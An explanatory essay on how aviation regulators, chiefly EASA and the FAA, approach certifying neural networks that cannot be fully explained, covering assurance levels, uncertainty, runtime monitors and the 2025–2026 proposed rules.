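# Certifying AI systems that cannot be fully explained: managing safety risk through uncertainty

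## Why a trained neural network cannot be certified like ordinary software

Safety certification is a formal finding by an authority or independent body that a product meets set requirements. Passenger aircraft need it before they may carry anyone, and nuclear plants, ships and many industrial machines go through some version of it. When a product contains software, certifiers have long relied mainly on a method in which engineers write down what the software must do, then show, piece by piece, that the code does this and nothing else.

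A neural network cannot be certified like ordinary software because its developers do not write rules for the task. They choose a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large collection of examples. The trained network may do its job well and still be a black box, meaning that people can observe its outputs but cannot explain the internal reasons for them well enough to check, so certifying it requires some other basis for confidence.

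### What certifiers ask of conventional software

Aviation has the most explicit version of the method, which starts from the possible harm rather than the code. Engineers list the ways each system can fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. They then grade these failure conditions by severity. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), limits how probable a condition of each grade may be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, sets the following limits, shown here with the software level that usually goes with each.

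| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
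| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The letters are assurance levels, which set how much work developers must put into a piece of software according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have. This pairing of level and severity holds for airliners but is looser for smaller aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), level D may be enough for a small drone even where a failure could mean loss of control.

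The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, and it comes from rough arithmetic for Concorde. As the FAA recounts, the British authority of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. This set a limit of one per ten million hours for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

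The FAA also limits the figure to hazards that behave statistically, such as parts that wear out or break. Software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right circumstances occur, so the standard method does not try to calculate the probability that level A software contains one. Engineers can rule out such errors in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively, but complex systems have too many states to test or even determine. For these systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is disciplined work on requirements, design and checking that becomes more extensive as the possible effect of an error becomes worse. The assurance of conventional software has always relied on such work because nobody could measure the probability of an error.

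The accepted standard for certifying airborne software is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. Developers start with high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do as seen from outside. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them, as a practitioner explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Traceability is the record of the links from each requirement to its code and back. Testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that should not be there.

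A cockpit warning might have to sound when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet, the landing gear is up and the pilot has not silenced the alarm. The requirement becomes a line of code with three conditions. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) explains to certifiers how to check this. Four tests are enough here. All three conditions hold in the first, and only one condition fails in each of the others, a different one each time. An inspector can read the requirement, the code and the tests in a few minutes.

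Following DO-178C does not prove that software is safe. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that the standard leaves implicit. They found it difficult to discern why a given activity supports a given conclusion. They also found that the argument depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, so code can trace perfectly to a requirement that is wrong. Part of the confidence in aviation's methods comes from their record. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because, combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, they have been accompanied by acceptable safety in service. It is fair to test whether neural networks can match that mixture of discipline, judgement and experience. Requiring complete understanding would hold them to a higher standard than ordinary software has ever had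 to meet.

### A network that finds a runway

Suppose a neural network locates the four corners of a runway in images from a camera in an airliner's nose, and the autopilot relies only on those positions to land in poor weather. A wrong position close to the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the function belongs at level A. Ordinary software would be assigned its level in the same way, and the FAA expects the existing method to serve as a starting point for trained networks too.

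The first difficulty is writing the requirements. A high-level requirement might be "Give the corners to within two metres whenever the runway is visible", but the low-level requirements would have to state which patterns of pixels are a runway, and nobody can write that down. If somebody could, a programmer would code it and there would be little need for a network. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026), a paper on safety components in industrial machinery, calls this lack of a specification linking concrete inputs to outputs the "semantic gap".

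A neural network that learns from images has training pictures in place of complete written requirements. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first such plan, the behaviour of a learned component lies in its training data and also depends on the learning process. The question of whether the requirements are complete and correct therefore becomes whether the pictures cover conditions such as wet asphalt, low sun, a parallel taxiway or a runway half closed for repairs. There is no master list of conditions to check them against. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes such surroundings as an open context, one that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions.

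A neural network runs on ordinary code, and engineers can trace every line of it to the network's definition, which specifies, for example, that a layer multiplies its inputs by certain weights. According to the FAA, traceability breaks one level up, between that definition and the requirements the network must meet. No weight corresponds to "runway edge" or to the two-metre limit, and the same code with different weights could detect ships instead.

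Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Processing one photograph runs practically every line. The code contains few decisions, typically whether a sum is above or below zero, and these go both ways thousands of times during that single run. A tester could therefore report full coverage after one test and have learnt almost nothing about how the network treats the next picture.

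Engineers also cannot list every possible input to a neural network. The gear warning has three conditions, which combine in eight ways. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 values for each of three colours, can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these pictures look like random noise, but nobody has a way to list the ones that matter. Failure analysis is difficult for a similar reason. Engineers normally go through the ways a component can fail and work out the effects, but the FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable.

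Developers test the network on a large set of pictures that it has never processed, which gives an error rate for similar pictures. This test does not establish whether the set resembles what the aircraft will encounter. Directly demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would also take more testing than anyone can carry out.

### Four properties that people run together

Complaints about neural networks tend to mix up non-determinism, unpredictability, opacity and lack of robustness. They have different causes and call for different remedies.

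Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different outputs. A network with fixed weights is effectively deterministic, so the same picture gives the same corners. Some hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny differences, but engineers can suppress these. EASA warned of confusion about this in 2020, and it persists even in the FAA's roadmap, which describes learned components as "fixed and deterministic" in one place and refers to "the stochastic nature of AI" in another. The exception is a network that keeps learning in service. EASA judged such systems incompatible with current certification processes, and the FAA has left them to research.

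A fixed network is unpredictable on new inputs. Nobody can tell what it will output for an image unlike those in its training set until they run it. More varied training data helps reduce this unpredictability, as does a narrower operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work.

A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output. A log can record every multiplication that led a network to misplace a runway corner and still contain no reason an investigator would accept. Opacity and unpredictability often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A random-number generator may have only a few lines of readable code, but nobody can guess its next number without running it. A network that has correctly found the same ten runways for years is opaque but fairly predictable on those runways in familiar weather.

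A network lacks robustness when a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. The input change may be too slight for a person to notice, and Rueß and Burton mention attacks that fool image networks by altering one pixel. Mathematical proof can help even when no one can explain the network's output. An engineer may be able to prove that, for every small alteration of a given picture, the corners move by less than some bound. The proof covers only small alterations of that picture, and it does not help if the network's output for the original picture was already wrong.

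### What opening the box would have to deliver

The methods used to certify ordinary software would work for a neural network only if the network could be thoroughly explained. A certifier would need an account of the rule the network follows, in terms that a written requirement could contain. The account would have to be faithful, meaning that the network actually works by this rule and does not just match it on the outputs observed so far. It would also have to be complete. Coverage analysis gives the certifier of ordinary software some reason to believe that the code contains no unintended function, and an explanation of a network would similarly have to rule out a second rule that takes over on some unusual image.

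Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can do part of this. EASA retells the case of a network that distinguished wolves from dogs with fairly good accuracy by using the snow in the background. Analyzing the features in its deeper layers could reveal this. The same kind of analysis might show that a runway finder relies on the mown grass beside the tarmac, and the developers could then make it safer by retraining it with pictures from desert airports. But finding one bad rule does not show that there are no others, and the certifier has to establish that there are none.

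The FAA was more pessimistic in 2024, when it held that nothing beyond the inputs and outputs can explain the internal dynamics of such a system. The wolf case suggests that this goes too far. Locherer and colleagues (2026) make the weaker but better supported claim that the part of a network responsible for a given behaviour cannot be separated from the rest, whereas conventional engineering ties each requirement to a particular part. They want developers to use models that an assessor can understand for the task at hand, but concede that this is difficult with complex or unfamiliar AI technology. Their paper is evidence of what assessors still lack, but it tests no interpretability method and so does not show how far that research could go. A method that completely explained even small networks would change these conclusions considerably.

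### Kinds of uncertainty

If reading a network cannot remove the doubt about it, engineers can still try to determine how much doubt there is and where it comes from. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation or noise in the world, and more data does not remove it. For example, in heavy rain, the same blurred image is compatible with several positions of the runway. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or study can reduce it. If a network has never processed an image of a snow-covered runway, its estimate of that runway's position is subject to epistemic uncertainty, though its output may not reflect this.

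One common way to separate them is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and to have each give both an estimate and a variance. The total variance then splits in two:

total variance = average of the networks' stated variances + variance of their estimates

The first term approximates the aleatory part and the second the epistemic part. Suppose, with invented figures, that five networks each output a standard deviation of 3 metres, and that their estimates of the runway centre line's position are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres. The total variance is 9 + 2 = 11, a standard deviation of 3.3 metres, and most of the variance is aleatory. On a snowy runway, the networks' standard deviations might stay at 3 metres while their estimates spread to −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 metres. The total variance is then 9 + 200 = 209, a standard deviation of 14.5 metres, and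 nearly all of the variance is epistemic. A single network would still output a standard deviation of 3 metres. One weakness of the method is that networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second sensor helps against rain, while more pictures or a narrower ODD help against snow. The boundary depends on the equipment, since noise for an ordinary camera may not hinder a radar. Rueß and Burton add "ontological" uncertainty, which is harder to deal with and arises when the specification itself omits conditions that the designers never thought of. It is an extreme form of ignorance, and variance is not guaranteed to rise when such conditions occur.

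There can also be doubt about the assurance argument, the structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Locherer and colleagues call the reduced trust in this argument that results from the other uncertainties "assurance uncertainty". For example, a test report may give an error rate to three decimal places without establishing whether the test pictures were suitable. They propose monitoring the argument while the system is in service, using indicators tied to the argument's claims. If a system that detects people misses someone in, say, five successive frames, the claim about its detection rate no longer holds, and the engineers have to find out why.

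### The argument in premises

EASA looked beyond explanation because it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough.

1. A function may enter service only if there is justified confidence that its failures are rare enough for the harm they would do.
2. For conventional software, that confidence comes largely from traceability, tests based on requirements, and coverage of the code, with the amount of work set by the assurance level.
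3. These methods do not show what a trained network will do, because its behaviour lies in data and weights.
4. Assurance of the data, training and testing (EASA's term is learning assurance), together with whatever explanations developers can give, restores some of the confidence but not enough for the more severe failure conditions. This is an empirical claim. Better interpretability could overturn it, and for minor failure conditions it may already be false.
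5. A residual risk therefore remains after all the planned assurance work, and nobody can bound it by examining the network alone.
6. Measures around the network can bring this risk down to an acceptable level, and developers can show that they do. Candidates include a human supervisor, a narrower ODD, and a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network in operation and can hand over to a simpler fallback. Most of the weight rests here. The FAA wants to know how anyone can be sure that the monitor is right, and why a backup that guarantees safety is not the primary system. One answer to the latter is that the backup is safe but less useful: it can break off a landing but not complete one.
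7. Therefore an authority can certify a network that nobody can fully explain, provided that the evidence for premise 6 is as strong as the severity of the failure demands.

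## EASA's AI safety risk mitigation, 2020 to 2024

"AI safety risk mitigation" is EASA's name for the measures that surround a network and contain its errors. It is the last of four building blocks in the agency's framework for trustworthy AI, and EASA developed it over four documents. EASA's first roadmap introduced the blocks in February 2020. In December 2021, the concept paper *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01) set objectives for developers whose systems assist people. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) rearranged the blocks. Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, added objectives for systems that share tasks with people.

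These documents give developers an early view of what EASA is likely to require. They are not law, but by 2023 EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with features that the existing rules do not cover. A proposed Issue 03 and a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, came later.

### Four blocks, with a gate in front

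The first block, trustworthiness analysis, comes before the other three. The developer describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what conditions, and then assesses its safety, security and ethical implications. The safety assessment includes the usual grading of failure conditions. EASA requires the whole analysis for all applications, even those that pose little risk.

This analysis produces two grades, the familiar assurance level and the "AI level", which govern the rest of the work. The AI level depends on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 systems have full authority to decide and act, and Issue 02 does not cover them.

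The second block, learning assurance, requires developers to show that their data are correct and represent the operational design domain, and that the network is robust and performs well on new data. The third block is explainability. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about how the network works internally, while pilots and air traffic controllers need timely information that fits their task. In 2023 EASA combined the engineers' part with learning assurance in a wider block called "AI assurance" and moved the pilots' part into one called "human factors for AI", but the rules on mitigation kept the older names.

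EASA's diagrams show a slider on each of the last three blocks because the depth of work varies by case. In 2020 EASA let the setting depend on the type of application, its criticality and "the relevance of the safety mitigations". A developer could have read this as permission to do less learning assurance if the system had a better monitor. The concept papers ruled this out. The amount of work now depends only on the AI level and the assurance level, and the developer considers mitigation afterwards.

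### From supervision to residual risk

The 2020 version of the fourth block rests on the expectation that, where nobody can open the black box far enough, supervising what the AI does may be an adequate substitute. EASA named five ways to supervise it:

- keep a human in command or in the loop
- monitor the output, disable the function when the output is wrong, and recover with a traditional backup
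- enclose the network in rule-based software
- have an independent AI agent monitor it
- in the longer term, "license" the AI, presumably much as authorities license pilots

These mitigations differ widely in what a certifier could check. Engineers can verify a rule that rejects any runway position more than 50 metres from the previous one, because the rule is ordinary software. An AI agent that monitors another AI is a second black box, and somebody has to justify confidence in it too. EASA acknowledged that the range was wide and that it might have to split the block.

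In 2021 EASA gave two new reasons for mitigation that do not quite agree. In its overview of the framework, it wrote of dealing with "the inherent uncertainty of AI". In the detailed chapter, it explained that some developers may find it impractical to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, which can leave a residual risk. The first reason implies that every network needs some protection, however diligent its developer, while the second implies that a developer who meets every objective needs none. The 2023 roadmap and Issue 02 put both reasons into a single sentence without resolving the difference, but the working rules follow the second.

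A third reason, given in the detailed chapter, is that AI is new to aviation and calls for precautions until there is in-service experience with it. This reason would also apply to a developer who had met every objective. It seems to me the soundest of the three because it does not depend on the developer's own judgement of how complete the work is.

At the same time, EASA shortened its list of ways to mitigate the risk. Issue 01 lists output monitoring with a traditional backup, licensing as a distant prospect, and a switch that lets the user turn the function off. Issue 02 repeats this list, and the 2023 roadmap has none. Human oversight became part of the AI levels and the work on human factors. EASA dropped enclosure in rules and the independent AI monitor from the list but left it open-ended, so a developer could still propose them.

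Both concept papers also misstate what mitigation achieves. EASA says the aim is to minimise the probability that the AI component produces unintended or unexplainable outputs. A monitor with a backup leaves that probability unchanged but reduces the chance that a bad output has any effect. A developer therefore needs evidence of how many of the network's errors the monitor catches, which a low error rate for the network does not provide.

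### SRM-01 and SRM-02

The fourth block has two objectives, and their text hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Under SRM-01, developers decide whether mitigation is necessary. Once they have defined the work for all the other blocks, they determine how fully they can meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives. They then decide whether the system needs an additional layer of protection to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

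EASA tells developers to consider five things: how well they have covered explainability and learning assurance, any relevant experience from service, the AI level, and the criticality of the component. A higher AI level or a more critical function makes mitigation more likely to be necessary. Developers should also re-examine any purely qualitative part of their analysis. The protection should be proportionate to the "residual risk/unknown", but EASA sets no threshold and no method for combining the five considerations. Two competent developers could therefore reach different answers for the same system, and the authority would have to judge between them.

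SRM-02 requires developers to provide mitigation if it is needed. EASA suggests two options, the monitor with a traditional backup and the off switch. It describes the switch as a way for users to avoid distraction by erroneous outputs, so the switch helps only when the user has noticed that something is wrong. Developers then have to evaluate the mitigation in the safety assessment and, if necessary, define and verify safety requirements for it. These "may include" sufficient independence from the AI component.

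That conditional wording is weak given how much independence matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network badly misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000 and its monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an undetected error occurs on one approach in 10 million. Now suppose low sun causes most of the network's errors and also impairs the monitor, which misses half of all the network's errors. An undetected error then occurs on one approach in 20,000, which is 500 times as often. Where an undetected error could kill people, it is hard to think of a case in which independence would not matter.

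EASA allows safety risk mitigation to make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, never for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. Developers who have not assessed what would happen to the aircraft if the system misplaced the runway cannot determine how quickly a monitor must react or how many errors it may miss. On security, an attacker who can corrupt the training data may also know what the monitor checks. An ethical problem, such as a system that encourages pilots to rely on it too much, may involve no faulty output for a monitor to detect.

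### A landing aid that officially needs no mitigation

The concept papers apply the objectives to several real or experimental systems. The most instructive is a visual landing aid from the company Daedalean, which resembles the runway finder described earlier but leaves the flying to the pilot. It is designed for small private aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. A camera in the nose takes pictures, a neural network works out the geometry of the runway, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and smooths it over time. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The system is at the lowest AI level, 1A, because it only informs the pilot, but its failures could still contribute to conditions as severe as "hazardous".

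The numbers show why the network cannot do this job alone. In 2021 EASA considered a guaranteed failure probability of less than one in 10,000 per image and compared it with the limit for a hazardous condition, one in 10 million per flight hour. If the system processed ten images a second (an assumed rate), an hour of flight would contain 36,000 of them. With independent errors, the expected number of failures would be

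36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6 per hour.

To stay within the limit on its own, the network would need a failure probability of about 3 in a trillion per image. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about a trillion independent test images with no errors. EASA therefore concluded that the design needs other protection, such as filtering or tracking.

A filter compares each new position with the recent ones and with how an aircraft can move, so it can discard a single implausible position. This works well against errors that come and go, but much less well against an error that persists, such as one caused by a misleading marking beside the runway that affects every picture during the approach. Successive pictures of one runway are nearly identical, so persistent errors are quite likely, and the simple multiplication above is a poor guide to them. EASA rightly wanted developers to analyse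 the filter and the network together.

Under SRM-01, the low AI level counts against mitigation, while the fairly high criticality counts in favour of it. There is little experience from service, as the flight tests in Issue 02 used uncertified hardware. The decision then depends on how fully the developer can cover learning assurance and explainability, and both concept papers state that all the objectives "can be fully covered". EASA therefore identified no mitigation under SRM-02.

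That answer is better read as an assumption made for the example than as a finding. EASA did not intend the use cases to be complete, and it acknowledged that the projects behind this one had not explicitly captured the full requirements.

The landing aid also has what amounts to a safety risk mitigation, although EASA recorded it under explainability, as a way to inform the user about unsafe conditions. The system estimates both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and it disables its outputs when the uncertainty is high or when an image is unlike those the network trained on. This is output monitoring and shutdown, the first measure that EASA suggests under SRM-02, and the backup is a pilot who can see the runway. EASA's suggestion about independence also falls under SRM-02, not explainability. It matters here because the system partly monitors itself, and a network can be wrong without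 its stated uncertainty rising. The general safety assessment ought to catch this problem, but a developer following the objectives one by one could miss it.

### How much learning assurance leaves open

"Fully covered" would also require accepted methods for meeting the objectives. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA said that some of these did not yet exist and that it expected a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to help fill the gaps. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice that announced the final report, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the two-year project to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three tasks: developing methods to assess whether data sets are complete and representative, to quantify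 guarantees of generalisation, and to verify robustness. The executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) is dated 28 May, about two months after Issue 02 appeared, so EASA had set objectives on all three subjects before it had the project's final results on how developers could meet them.

This does not show how far the project closed the gaps. The use cases in the concept papers give a more concrete idea of the size of those gaps.

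Generalisation is how well a network performs on inputs it has not processed before. Issue 02 requires developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. The simplest approach is to test on fresh data. If a network makes no errors on *n* independent test images, the developer can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images, which is feasible. But the result holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter, and 30,000 frames from a few hundred landings are equivalent to far fewer independent images.

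A tool from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, helps controllers space landing aircraft by time instead of distance. Machine-learning models predict how long each aircraft will take to fly the final approach, and the tool displays how far it should be behind the aircraft ahead. The main difficulty is data completeness, because there are not enough data to prove the models safe for every combination of aircraft type, airline, wind and runway. The developers therefore check the error rate separately for many subsets of the data, such as one aircraft type or one airline. One target is that no more than 1% of aircraft pairs may be closer in time than the closest 1% were under the old distance rules in light wind. The tool uses the models only for subsets that meet their targets with enough confidence. For the rest, it uses a conservative calculation without machine learning.

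I find this the most convincing design in the concept papers. The developers identified where they lack evidence and have the fallback take over there, without claiming to have removed the uncertainty. The FAA has asked why a safe backup should not be the primary system. In this case, the conservative calculation could handle every landing, but using it for all of them would reduce runway capacity. However, experts chose which features to check, so they could have missed a bad subset defined by a feature nobody thought of. About 300 error-free cases are enough to support a target of 1%, but the same method could not support a target of one in a billion.

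A Eurocontrol network predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. Although its developers had roughly 370 million data samples, far more than most projects can expect, EASA records that the network's robustness "remains to be investigated", including how it handles an unknown airport or aircraft type. If its robustness proves inadequate, the service can continue with the previous calculation method, at lower performance.

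### The excluded levels

Issue 02 also limited what EASA would accept at first. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA would accept no AI component containing an item at assurance level A or B, the levels that usually go with catastrophic and hazardous failures on an airliner. The landing aid is for small aircraft, where assurance levels are less strictly tied to the severity of failures, so its hazardous failures do not necessarily exclude it. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, EASA would accept only level D. Air traffic management has its own scale, and there EASA also excluded a level that its comparison of the scales places beside aircraft level C, which is allowed. The wording was firmer than in 2021, when EASA only anticipated "a limitation".

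EASA gave two reasons for the exclusion. There was little operational experience with the guidance, and no accepted way yet existed to meet some of the harder objectives for the highest levels. Neither reason concerns monitors or backups, so the exclusion appears at first to reflect doubt only about learning assurance.

The purpose of mitigation is to make up for objectives that developers cannot fully meet. Yet when methods were missing at level A, EASA excluded the applications rather than requiring a very good monitor and an independent backup. This suggests that it did not trust mitigation at that level.

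A second rule supports this reading. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to one part of a system because an independent part would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. EASA does not allow this for items within an AI component. Even if an independent monitor made the level A runway finder described earlier far safer, the network would stay at level A and EASA would still exclude it.

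A more charitable interpretation is that EASA may have had no particular doubt about monitors, but lacked a measurement of the gap they would have to fill. Protection has to be proportionate to the residual risk, which is impossible to demonstrate if nobody can estimate that risk. Mitigation was also only ever for objectives that were partially covered, not for those with no accepted way to meet them.

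I think the exclusion is still a concession, though a limited one. EASA declined to let developers rely on mitigation at the highest levels, but it did not find that mitigation fails there. So where failures would be worst, EASA offers no support for the sixth premise of the argument for certifying unexplained networks, which is that measures around the network can make the risk acceptable. Mitigation can count at levels C and D, but failures there would do less harm and developers have less to prove through learning assurance.

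EASA described the limit as temporary and promised to revisit it as experience accumulates. Experience at the lower levels will help only up to a point. On an airliner, the maximum allowed probability of a catastrophic failure condition is 10,000 times lower than that of a major one. Years of good service at level C could show that a monitor catches common errors and that its fallback works, but they would include very few, if any, of the rare errors that matter at level A.

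## The aviation rules proposed in 2025 and 2026

EASA began turning its concept papers into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposed rules cover only AI that people supervise. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that run without a person watching them.

### Legal basis and status

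EASA wrote the NPA in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, a general European law of 2024. That section sets requirements for high-risk AI on data, human oversight, robustness and several other subjects. Aviation already had its own safety law, so the Act applies to it indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The NPA covers the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies, and EASA wants the framework to be usable in other domains later.

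NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal will link it to the existing aviation regulations. EASA lists the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and information security among those affected. Until the second proposal appears, developers can learn what kind of evidence EASA wants, but not exactly where existing approvals will require it.

EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA had not issued it by 10 September, when Ryan (2026) reported on the rulemaking in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. While the consultation was open, the European Commission also proposed amending the laws behind the rules, the AI Act and the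 basic aviation regulation, through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### The AI levels

Proposed Issue 03 contains the fullest version of the AI levels. The table follows the summary in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on that document's opening chapters.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with the AI |
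| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Make every decision |
| 2A | Carries out actions to help a person reach a goal | Oversee the AI and can override it at any moment |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, as a teammate | Oversee the AI, can override it and remain mainly responsible |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguard it from a distance and step in when alerted |
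| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Take no part |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, partly in preparation for approvals that are years away. In Halldale's article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects the first approvals at Levels 2 and 3A no earlier than 2035, and at Level 3B only in 2050.

### What NPA 2025-07 requires

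The proposal allows networks trained on labelled or unlabelled data, but they may learn only offline. To improve a model already in service, a developer has to train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. EASA also limits how critical the first AI systems may be. Issue 02 had already excluded most items at assurance levels A and B.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses "uncertainty in outcomes", changes in performance over time, and behaviour on data from outside the intended operational domain. The proposal relies largely on the user to deal with uncertain outcomes. Developers must provide explanations and design the system around people, so that operators understand its limitations and can intervene safely. For example, a pilot might need to know that a displayed runway position is a rough estimate.

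Most of the work to address operation outside the ODD comes before the system enters service. Developers must define the domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it accurately. The data sets must also be independent of one another. The training company CAE adds that applicants must complete a risk assessment before they seek authorisation. The assessment must cover hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary failures, and applicants must update it as they discover new hazards.

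Once the system is in service, organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. How much this monitoring can detect depends on how often errors occur. In an invented example, a runway finder badly misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, and a new type of runway lighting doubles this rate. In 100,000 approaches, the operators would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If they investigate whenever the count reaches 16, they will have a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate has not changed, and will detect a doubling about 84% of the time. A fleet that makes 1,000 approaches a day would need 100 days to collect these data.

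For an error that occurs once in 10 million approaches, the same test would take this fleet about 270 years, so this kind of monitoring is useful mainly for catching a decline in ordinary performance. The count also includes only errors that somebody notices.

### A boundary in place of traceability

Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's 2023 roadmap. EASA (2026) announced that the issue adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI. These are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. The consultation ran until 12 August 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds that large language models are also in scope, under strict limits on criticality.

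According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, so it aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". The developer sets the boundary by describing the conditions in which the system may work, once for the whole system (the operational domain) and again in finer detail for the AI part (the ODD). EASA treats these two descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it arose in conditions the developer had declared the system could handle.

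This is weaker evidence than the traceability it replaces, which links what the software must do to specific lines of code. The ODD only defines the conditions in which the software operates, and a network can misplace a runway on a clear day, well inside those conditions. The ODD becomes useful when developers combine it with tests that cover the whole domain, but even a modest domain is hard to cover. An ODD with 12 properties, such as light, visibility and runway width, each divided into five ranges, has 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. Developers have to choose which to test and justify their choice.

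A condition that nobody thought to list, such as snow on the runway, would also count as inside the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a related weakness in EASA's framework, which gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a whole system operates into evidence about its AI part. Developers must define the operational domain, the ODD and the networks, and keep them consistent. The substitute for traceability will itself be hard to trace if the links between these are unclear.

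"Bounded" can therefore describe either the operating conditions or the error rate. A developer can bound the conditions in writing by defining an ODD. A certifier also needs a limit on how often the network is wrong within those conditions, and that limit still depends on the statistical evidence that learning assurance was meant to supply.

### Net safety benefit

Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it might prevent. Under Proposed Issue 03, as the essay describes it, a developer who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level reduced by one level. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA governance board would decide each case.

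The idea has a sound basis. If a warning system prevents many more accidents than it causes, keeping it out of aircraft because its developer cannot complete every item of assurance leads to more deaths. This could plausibly happen with a small aircraft that has no landing guidance.

A lower assurance level could reduce a system's net benefit, which is the number of accidents it prevents minus the number it causes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warning system would prevent 10 accidents in every 10 million flights and cause 2 through false alarms, for a net benefit of 8. At a lower assurance level, the developer would do less work to build and check the system carefully, so false alarms could cause more accidents. If they caused 12 instead of 2, the system would do more harm than good. The board would therefore need evidence about the system as built to the lower level, which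 a developer seeking a reduction may not have.

EASA would also let developers gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data. This could show how often a warning system would have correctly sounded an alarm. But if nobody acts on the outputs, it cannot show how crews would respond to false alarms, and those responses may cause most of the harm.

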